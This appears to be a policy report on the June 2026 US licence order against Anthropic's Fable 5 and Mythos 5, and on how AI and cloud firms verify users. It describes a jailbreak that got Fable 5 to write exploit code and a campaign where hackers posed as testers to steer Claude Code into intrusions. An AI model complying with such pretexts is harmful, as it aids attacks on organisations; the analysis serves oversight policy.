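Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards that block many requests about hacking and pass them to another model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

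The dates below come from two Anthropic posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from three letters by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reporters obtained.

| Date | Commerce Department | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Requires a licence to give any foreign national either model | Switches both models off for all customers |
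| 26 June | Drops the requirement for Mythos 5 at listed organisations | Begins restoring Mythos 5 to them |
| 30 June | Drops the requirement for both models | Announces the return of Fable 5 |
| 1 July | No new step | Restores Fable 5 worldwide on its own apps and API |

The first letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the central clause, which required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had roughly 90 minutes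 to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Lutnick's order barred only foreign nationals, so an American citizen in the United States could still lawfully have used Fable 5. But Anthropic later said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

He withdrew the licence requirement after 18 days. In return, Spencer Fane reports, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. On 30 June, Anthropic gave no date for restoring access to customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and promised only to do so as quickly as possible.

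### The reason for the order and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that he gave no details.

The immediate cause of the order was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon, and that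 Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. When it repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to restore access to its product. But more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, and Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

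Officials may also have worried about who already had access. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a related report that a China-linked group had gained access, which raised fears of distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

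These explanations point to different remedies. If the problem was a jailbreak, the remedy is to repair the safeguards, because an American writing ransomware through a coding app could have used it too. If the problem was a partner's ties to China, the government needed to check the ownership and connections of some 200 organisations. Checking individuals makes most sense against foreign intelligence officers posing as ordinary customers, though an intelligence service can probably supply its officers with convincing papers. The order was much broader than any of these reasons required, because it also barred people such as Canadian nurses and Japanese schoolteachers.

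The government then lifted the order. The commitments made public did not include an identity check. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

### Deemed exports

Under US export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. For example, a chip company in Texas may need a licence before showing a controlled design to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa, because doing so counts as exporting the design to Brazil.

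The chip company can follow this rule because, as the engineer's employer, it saw his immigration papers when it hired him and it decides who can open the file. Anthropic was in the same position with its own foreign staff, whom the order also covered. But Rozenshtein points out that barring them might have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

The term "foreign person" in these regulations excludes lawful permanent residents, so a French citizen with a green card was free to use Fable 5 in the United States, even though Anthropic's public statement referred to "any foreign national". A passport check would have wrongly excluded her. Gizmodo reported speculation that Anthropic might satisfy the government by using its new identity checks to admit only proven citizens, but an American driving licence doesn't show whether its holder is a citizen, so a check that accepts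 one would have had to require further evidence.

The term also covers organisations not incorporated in the United States, but this does little to stop the front company from the earlier example, which a sanctioned weapons maker secretly owns. If the weapons maker registered it in Delaware, the front company would not be a foreign person, whoever owned it. Its engineers might be foreign persons, but the API provider would see only the company's key.

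It is also unclear whether using a hosted model releases any technology at all. Rozenshtein sets out three things that Commerce could have meant to control, and each would require a check on different people:

- The model's weights. These never leave Anthropic's servers, so only staff who can handle them would need checking.
- Particular outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack. These might count as technology in their own right. The company would then need to know the nationality of anyone who asked for them, which is close to a tiered rule.
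- Any use of the model. This would bring in every user, as an end-user rule does.

The wording of the letter and Anthropic's response both fit the broadest reading, which is also the hardest to defend legally. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user sees an answer but never the weights or the source code, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract what the model can do. The essay answers that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work.

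The bureau's older view that remote computing is not an export also counts against the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the provision on military intelligence is tied to specific countries, and calls its use against every foreign person unprecedented. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The case was pending when Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

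### Why nobody could sort the users

People used Fable 5 through Anthropic's apps and API, three large cloud platforms, and products that other companies had built on any of these. An analysis in the National Law Review warned businesses to look for the model in their internal tools, sales platforms and coding software, and in agents that send requests without anyone typing them. Some products switch to the newest model automatically, so a company might have been using Fable 5 without choosing it.

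Suppose the doctor in the hospital example was an Indian citizen on a work visa, and she asked her question about two drugs that Friday afternoon through an assistant running on Fable 5. The hospital knew her status because American employers must check that new staff have the right to work. Nobody further along the chain knew it, because her question arrived under the software firm's key.

To block her but keep access for her American colleagues, the hospital would have had to sort several thousand staff by immigration status and send the result to the software firm. The firm would have had to build a way to block some of them, and the marketplace and Anthropic would have had to trust that it worked. All this would have had to happen for every organisation that used the model by about seven that evening.

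Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been quicker, but it would have missed the doctor, who was in the United States, and anyone abroad who used a virtual private network to appear to be there. Checking nationality without location would also have been inadequate. The letter required a licence for any destination as well as for any foreign person, so on the broad reading it probably also covered an American tourist using Fable 5 in Paris. A check at sign-up can't detect that a customer has since travelled abroad.

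Autonomous agents are harder still, because one request may serve several people. An agent might review code for a team of nine Americans and one Canadian and leave its findings in a folder that all ten can open. If reading the model's output counts as a release, a release occurs when the Canadian reads the findings, even though he requested nothing. To prevent that, the team would have to keep him out of the folder or do without the agent.

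### The organisations cleared on 26 June

Lutnick's second letter avoided most of this by naming organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees", according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It could also give the model to its own foreign staff again. Semafor put the list at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

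The published conditions were few. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. He kept the right to change the list at any time. The passages that Axios and Semafor quoted do not require an organisation to check its staff, keep a register of users or report who logged in.

Control seems to have been divided in the usual way for business software. The government chose the organisations, Anthropic opened access for them, and each organisation presumably decided which of its employees got an account. Nobody had to sort those employees by nationality any more, but somebody had to know who was an employee. Read literally, the exemption did not cover a Canadian contractor working for a listed electricity company, or foreign customers of a product the company built on Mythos 5. An employer can check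 its payroll to see whether someone works for it, and for most staff the answer stays the same for years.

This arrangement would not have identified a dishonest employee. It relied on the employer to choose its people carefully and notice if one of them misused the model. That is reasonable for a bank's security team, which has experienced managers and detailed logs, but less reasonable for a company that exists mainly on paper.

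The list outlasted the legal requirement behind it. On 30 June, when a licence was no longer needed, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners in America and abroad.

OpenAI had begun a similar arrangement on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a preview through the API and Codex, its coding tool, but not yet through ChatGPT, its consumer app. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that the administration would approve customers case by case, and says the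 criteria were unclear.

OpenAI's announcement contains no rule on the nationality of its partners' staff. The company also had an easier task than Anthropic because it had not yet released the model, so it could add customers one at a time without cutting anyone off. It still objected to the process becoming permanent, saying that the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems.

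In the June clearances, the government tried out an end-user check that stopped at the organisation, so the clearances don't show that the permit-holder rule works. A power company that uses Mythos 5 to search its own network for flaws is an end user, because it doesn't make the model available to anyone else. The organisation holding something like a permit was Anthropic. In the hospital example, this check would have approved the hospital and left the hospital to check the doctor.

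### Other explanations for the shutdown

Anthropic's first encounter with an end-user rule ended in a worldwide shutdown within hours, but the lack of notice explains much of that, so the shutdown doesn't prove that such a rule can't work. With six months to prepare, Anthropic could have asked its direct customers to declare their status and required cloud platforms, by contract, to ask theirs. Some declarations would have been false, but banks also have customers who lie, and they don't respond to a new rule by immediately closing every account.

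The 18 days that followed are slightly stronger evidence, because Anthropic had time to reopen Fable 5 to at least some customers who could prove they were American, and it didn't. Sorting customers by nationality may have been hard even with more time. But it is equally possible that the company, which was meeting officials almost daily, didn't want to build a nationality check it hoped never to need.

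Nationality was also an unusual thing to check. A company could run ordinary know-your-customer checks on every user without learning who held a green card. It could also run those checks once, at sign-up, whereas Anthropic had to work out the status of people already using the model. So Anthropic's failure to sort users by nationality doesn't show that it would have failed to identify them.

Anthropic chose to comply by shutting the models down completely, even if the alternatives were poor. It could have kept them running for a few large customers that certified that all their workers were Americans located in the United States. But one wrong certificate might have led to prosecution, while cutting off every customer carried no legal risk under the order. Banks reason similarly when they drop a whole class of customers to avoid a fine. A government that wants a narrower response has to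 give companies a defence for honest mistakes, and nothing in the published accounts of the June letter suggests that it offered one.

The 26 June list had advantages that a general rule would lack. It was short and covered one specialised model, and many of the organisations on it had probably already gone through Anthropic's invitation process for Glasswing. The time it took to approve 100 well-known institutions is a poor guide to how long it would take to approve 100,000 small software firms. Nobody published counts of attacks or attempted misuse before and after each letter, so the episode provides evidence about whether companies can apply such restrictions, but hardly any about whether the restrictions prevent harm.

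## What AI and cloud companies check today

Anthropic had been checking some users' identity documents for about two months when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026. It asked few users for documents, and used them to confirm identity, not to sort users by nationality. Anthropic and OpenAI also check some organisations, and both are stricter with customers who want a model's help with hacking. The companies set most of these rules themselves, in help pages and contract terms that they can change.

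### Identity checks on individuals

According to the April version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask a user for identification when they try to use "certain capabilities", during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic did not name the capabilities. In a statement in Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the check applied more narrowly, to a small number of cases in which a user's activity suggested fraud or abuse.

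The user photographs an original government document, such as a passport or driving licence, and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco, collects and holds the images. Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can open a record on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but says it keeps no copies. A thief who copied Anthropic's prompt logs would therefore not automatically get the images too, but a thief with the login of an employee who reviews appeals might reach both.

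Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June and put it into effect on 8 July, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the policy's section on verification. Under that section, Anthropic may collect the user's identity document and the details on it, a photo or video of the user, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements that software uses to match a selfie to a document. The section also covers age checks, whose result may show only whether the user is old enough.

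Neither the April page nor the July policy requires every user to show a document, though headlines such as TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* and CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* could leave that impression. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the spokesperson Thariq Shihipar said the check gave the small subset of users with flagged accounts a way to appeal instead of losing access. He also said the policy was unrelated to Fable or Mythos.

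The help page still lets Anthropic check people in more cases than Shihipar describes, including someone who has done nothing suspicious but wants a particular capability. A small subset of users could also be a lot of people. Claude has tens of millions of monthly users, according to The Next Web, and one in a thousand of 20 million would be 20,000.

The July changes apply only to Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* excludes the Team and Enterprise plans and the developer platform, through which other companies build products on its models. The changes would therefore not cover the doctor in the hospital example or the lone user writing ransomware on another company's coding app. Anthropic would have to rely on the companies in between to identify either of them.

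It is unclear how long Persona keeps the images. In April, Anthropic said that Persona had to delete them in line with "the retention limits we've set", but did not give the limits. A newer version of *Identity verification on Claude* omits that sentence, though the contract with Persona may not have changed. CyberInsider found no retention period for documents, selfies or face templates in the privacy policy either, only a general promise to keep personal data no longer than reasonably necessary.

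Anthropic is much more specific about how long it keeps conversations. According to *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after a consumer deletes it. But if its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. If the lone user had written his ransomware on Claude itself in January and the system had flagged the conversation, investigators could still have found it after an attack in June.

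People who fail the check can try again several times and then ask Anthropic to review their case. The April page listed several reasons Anthropic might ban someone even after they pass, including repeated rule-breaking, opening an account from an unsupported country, and being under 18, which a passport could reveal. Banned users can log in to send an appeal to Anthropic's Safeguards team. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* adds that banned consumers can delete their accounts and export their data, though the company may restrict the export depending on what they did.

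Help Net Security reported in April that Anthropic was the first major chatbot company to introduce identity checks, and that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini did not require them. This is only partly right about OpenAI. Its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally needs a copy of a user's government ID to confirm they are eligible for its services, and that it makes no exceptions. So both Anthropic and OpenAI ask some consumers for documents and let most use the chatbot without showing any.

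### Organisations and their owners

OpenAI started verifying organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes how someone had to show a government identity document to unlock advanced models on OpenAI's developer platform. One document could verify only one organisation at a time. The check showed that a real person had applied, but an identity document is poor evidence that the applicant's company exists or does what it claims.

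OpenAI now has a separate business check, which some features require instead of the identity check or in addition to it. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, applicants should have ready the organisation's legal name, address and contact information, and an accurate description of what it does or how it will use OpenAI. The company may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the organisation. Reviewers may compare the answers with company or tax registers and screen the organisation for risk.

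This is fairly close to a bank's check on a new business customer, except that the list of things to prepare does not include the company's owners. The front company that a sanctioned weapons maker secretly owns could satisfy every item on the list, because it has a real registration number, a real rented office and a director with a valid passport. OpenAI's risk screening might still expose it, or a reviewer might ask who owned it, but OpenAI does not promise either in its published instructions.

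Failing the check also has limited consequences. An organisation that OpenAI does not approve keeps the access it already had. The check controls access only to certain models and features, so a company that never asks for those may never go through it.

Anthropic's help page now also covers business verification. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, plus identification from the person applying. Since September 2025, it has refused any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a country it does not serve, such as China. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from these countries had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere.

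The Singaporean company with a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder, discussed under the November chip rule, would pass the 50 per cent test. A chain of companies is harder to judge. If a Shenzhen firm owns 60 per cent of a Dubai holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a Singaporean software company, multiplying the stakes gives the Shenzhen firm 36 per cent of the software company. But it has a majority at each step, so it can probably decide who runs the business. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts indirect stakes, but its broader wording about control suggests that it would refuse this customer.

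The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the rule extends beyond direct customers and names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies it could affect. Enforcing the rule against indirect customers would be difficult. Anthropic's announcement does not specify what evidence of ownership a customer must provide, and customers give a registration number in the business check, which does not mention shareholders. Anthropic could easily find a subsidiary that carries its parent's name, but to find one that hides its parent, it would need ownership records, a tip-off, or suspicious use that led it to investigate.

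Anthropic's 50 per cent threshold is also double the 25 per cent at which American banks must identify a beneficial owner. A bank can still accept the customer after identifying the owner, while Anthropic uses its threshold to turn customers away. But to apply a 50 per cent ban properly, a company must also ask about smaller shareholdings, because several may belong to the same group.

### Approval for hacking work

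The companies check customers most closely when they want fewer restrictions on hacking. Anthropic initially gave its first Mythos model to around 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). It later extended Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, to about 150 more. OpenAI is more open, inviting both individuals and organisations to apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak.

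Daybreak has two levels above ordinary use. With Daybreak Blue, several of OpenAI's general-purpose models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as analysing malware or deciding which flaws to fix first. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and writing working exploits, and gives access to OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models. The most restricted of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. OpenAI also withholds more from Blue customers as its models improve. For example, it relaxes refusals in its GPT-6.2 models only for Red customers.

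| Programme and route | Who must pass the check | Who decides | Staff | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | The organisation | Anthropic, with government involvement since June 2026 | The June clearance covered employees of listed organisations | The published terms of that clearance do not mention them |
| Daybreak, individual | The person | OpenAI, with Persona checking identity | None | No access |
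| Daybreak, organisation | The organisation | OpenAI | Those for whom an administrator enables it | No access |
| Daybreak, partner | The partner company | OpenAI | Trained partner staff | Results, without direct access to the model |

With a few exceptions, the individual route leads only to Blue. An applicant must be an adult with a paid account and must pass a government identity check through Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the user's device. Since 1 October 2026, everyone on this route has needed a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to log in. The approved person could still lend someone the key, but a thief would need more than a guessed or bought password.

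Organisations apply separately. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks for identification and a professional use case, and asks whether the applicant is working for a government. The answers and attestations become part of OpenAI's contract with the organisation, so a false statement is a breach. That would deter an established security firm more than a front company.

After approval, the organisation decides which of its people get access. OpenAI leaves Daybreak switched off until an administrator enables it for particular users, groups or software projects. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* also refers to a list of approved users. OpenAI does not describe an identity check on each employee. The June clearance for Mythos 5 was similar, in that the government named organisations and let them choose which staff got access.

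OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list. A thief therefore couldn't use a stolen API key from their own network, though a dishonest employee inside the customer's organisation could still use the key.

OpenAI prohibits organisations from reselling Daybreak or building it into a product for outside users. The front company could not lawfully get approval for its own security team and then offer the less restricted model to its customers. A flow-down duty would have allowed this if the company checked those customers. The ban means OpenAI doesn't have to rely on customer checks it can't see, but it must still detect organisations that ignore it.

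The exception is a partner programme, OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. A security company can build approved functions into its products, or have its own trained staff run the model and give clients the results. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* describes an earlier version similarly, with only the partner having direct access to the model. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco among the companies that joined when the programme expanded. OpenAI expects partners to have safeguards, monitoring and human review, but its description of the programme does not mention identity checks on the partners' clients.

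In the hospital example, the software firm could not give the hospital Daybreak along with the doctor's assistant. The hospital could apply for access for its own security team, or hire a partner to look for flaws in its network. If it hired a partner, OpenAI might never learn the names of the hospital's staff. The partner would have to confirm that the hospital owned the network, because OpenAI's rules forbid testing someone else's network without permission.

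OpenAI requires Daybreak approval for looser safeguards, not for access to the model. The doctor can use GPT-6.2 Astra with ordinary safeguards and no approval, while an approved tester gets fewer refusals from the same model. This also suggests an answer to the objection that a tiered rule based on a list of models would force even the doctor through a check. Because the tester applied in advance, the identity check doesn't delay urgent requests.

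The safeguards still have to detect dangerous requests from unapproved users, and they will sometimes make mistakes. If they block a harmless request, the user is usually just refused an answer, which is far less serious than a police report. If they miss a dangerous one, the model helps someone OpenAI has never checked. OpenAI tells applicants that the extra identification works alongside its other safeguards and is not expected to stop all misuse.

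### Cloud accounts and the users behind them

Cloud platforms can show which account sent a request because every request includes that account's credentials. This authentication falls well short of a full know-your-customer check.

In *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey of ways to govern AI models while people are using them, Samar Ansari finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms already have a technical basis in commercial products. But his top rating, "currently deployable", requires only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, and he states that it does not measure how complete the resulting control is. A provider could have the login and record-keeping systems that customer checks need without verifying its customers' identities.

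Ansari also explains why checks designed for training do not carry over easily to API use. Training a large model is a long and expensive job, so the cloud provider has time to investigate the company doing it. API customers send huge numbers of small requests, often generated by software.

Ansari found that his readiness ratings hold only if the deployer cooperates and any end user trying to defeat the mechanisms has low or medium ability. A deployer might lie about which model it is running, and a user might spread requests across many accounts so that each looks harmless. He rates none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms independently, agreed with Ansari on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

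Logs also don't necessarily identify the end user. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which host AI models, have let customers switch on detailed logging of prompts and answers to their own storage. These logs are separate from the records Google keeps to detect abuse. If the software firm had switched on this logging, it could find the doctor's question and the time it arrived. Her name would appear only if the firm's software had attached it or she had typed it.

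A developer's approval can carry over to a cloud platform. OpenAI lists separate model names for Daybreak Blue and Red customers on Amazon Bedrock, so an approved organisation doesn't have to use OpenAI's own servers. But the approval still covers only the organisation and its internal work. A hospital that bought an ordinary assistant through Bedrock would gain nothing from that approval, and neither OpenAI nor Amazon would learn more about the doctor using the assistant.

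### Refusals and errors

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives figures on its help pages for how many people start an identity check, how many finish it, or how many honest applicants it turns away. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the checks mostly stop impostors or honest applicants with bad cameras.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user described passing Persona's check and then repeatedly seeing a message that their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. Support staff reportedly said they could not find the cause. Since the message covered both possibilities, the problem may not have been the user's identity. OpenAI makes its own decision after Persona's check and can reject someone whose passport is genuine.

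Another forum user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical document. OpenAI rejected the organisation's verification and did not let it try again. This was harsh for what seems to have been an honest mistake, though unlimited attempts would also help people testing forged documents. According to OpenAI's help page, its staff cannot override a result and will not give further details of a decision. Anthropic promises several attempts and a form for reaching a person, which gives someone with an unusual document a chance to explain.

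Two posts are too few to show how common such failures are. People who pass the check in five minutes rarely write about it, and criminals it turns away have no reason to complain in public. The companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of checks, refusals and successful appeals, without identifying anyone.

### Commitments in safety frameworks

Help pages describe current practice, but they are easy to change, as the missing sentence about deletion shows. AI companies make more formal promises in their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34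 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

These scores cover risk management in general, so a company could score well overall with a weak promise on customer checks, or badly with a strong one. The study also came out in December 2025, before Anthropic's identity checks and the launch of Daybreak. It is mainly useful here for judging how far to rely on a KYC promise in such a document. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development. A company that promises customer checks "as appropriate" can decide that they were never appropriate, and an auditor would struggle to prove that it had broken its promise.

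A firm promise would not prove much about what a company does either. The researchers assessed what companies had written down, and they caution that practice may differ. To test a KYC commitment, an auditor would need to see a sample of customer files, including those of applicants the company refused, and check whether the evidence in each file supported the decision.

Putting a customer check in a framework could still have legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a developer specified in its framework which customers it would check, what evidence it would require and which capabilities would trigger a check, the state would have specific commitments to enforce. The developer would also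 risk fines that a vaguer competitor avoids, which gives it a reason to leave the details on a help page.

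## Misuse cases and which check would have caught them

Published misuse cases also help in judging customer checks, because they often show who was really using a service and how investigators found out. Five cases are documented well enough to compare, and they involve three kinds of identity failure, each of which defeats a different check.

A person using a false identity opens an account under an invented name or employer, or somebody else's. Checking documents and registers is meant to catch this. When there is a hidden beneficiary, the account holder is real and may describe itself truthfully, but somebody else benefits. To catch this, the provider would have to ask who owns the customer and whom the customer serves. When an account is stolen, a thief uses the login or API key of an honest customer who already passed the check. The provider's file is accurate about the customer but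 doesn't identify the thief.

### Computing power for somebody else

Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account that gave it access to Nvidia's restricted A100 and H100 chips. It bought the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, according to OODA Loop. Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* cites a March 2024 tender document for the purchase, which did not specify the project. Reuters found the purchase by reading more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases. Taipei Times (2024) reported that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, and that four of them named Amazon.

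The university had published the purchase at home, so its role could have been hidden only from Amazon. Yunda knew who its customer was, but the reports do not establish whether Amazon also knew.

No company was deploying a model in this case, so the closest equivalent to a permit holder was Amazon, which supplied the computing power. A check on Amazon would have revealed nothing about the university. A check that went past Yunda to the organisation using the servers would probably have identified the university, but Amazon could still have accepted the business because US export rules did not then cover cloud access. Amazon said it complied with all applicable laws.

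The purchase was also small. If a server with eight H100s cost $100 an hour, the university's money would have paid for 280 hours, or less than 12 days. Eight H100s have about 1 per cent of the capacity at which the November 2026 remote-access rule applies, so the purchase would not have triggered a check set at that threshold.

Another buyer on the Reuters list, a state-backed centre for chip-design software, spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas Amazon account to use Anthropic's Claude 3 model. Anthropic said it did not allow customers or end users in China, so knowing the centre's name would have been enough for it to refuse access. But it needed Amazon or an intermediary to provide that name.

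The allegations against Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, involve far more computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relays a New York Times investigation reporting that Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. Megaspeed allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Even at $50,000 a chip, that sum would buy 40,000 chips.

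According to Thairath, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining who paid for it. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator from Arkansas, wrote to the Commerce Department that Megaspeed was a spin-off of 7Road, which he called a Chinese government-owned cloud company. Megaspeed has denied all the allegations, and Nvidia has denied that it has ties to China.

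American and Singaporean authorities opened inquiries into Megaspeed. According to Crypto News Navigator, the company was not on any US trade restriction list in December 2025. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The listing is an administrative decision, not a court verdict on the smuggling allegations.

If the allegations are true, Megaspeed knew who was using the chips, but its suppliers may not have known. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, system builders and cloud companies, which makes the final user hard to identify. A thorough check on Megaspeed's owners and funding might have raised suspicion, because Egan and Heim list money that a customer cannot explain as a warning sign. This supports examining a few large companies closely. But Nvidia, which said it had found no evidence of diversion,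 had billions of dollars in sales at stake, so an outside investigator might have been more willing to keep investigating.

A rule that left Megaspeed to identify its own users would have depended on records kept by the company under suspicion.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

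The operators told the model in their prompts that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Nobody verified this claim. Anthropic doesn't say what names, companies or payment details were on the accounts, so it is unclear whether the operators also deceived Anthropic when they signed up.

Anthropic noticed the campaign because the attack lasted so long. It then spent ten days working out the campaign's full extent, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organisations.

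A permit-holder rule would have checked Anthropic, not the operators who misused its model. An end-user rule would have made the operators prove who they were, and a reviewer might have discovered that the security firm they claimed to work for didn't exist or didn't employ them. That would probably have delayed them but is unlikely to have done much more, since a state can give its hackers a real company to work for.

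Under a tiered rule, Anthropic would have had trouble deciding when to demand proof of identity, because the operators divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. By the time Anthropic could see that the tasks were connected, it had enough evidence to ban the accounts without checking anyone's identity.

### Accounts opened to copy a model

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional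 committee, according to Just Security. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the account records.

The companies got around Anthropic's ban on customers in China by using resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The resellers knew who was paying them, while Anthropic had thousands of false account details and technical traces from the traffic.

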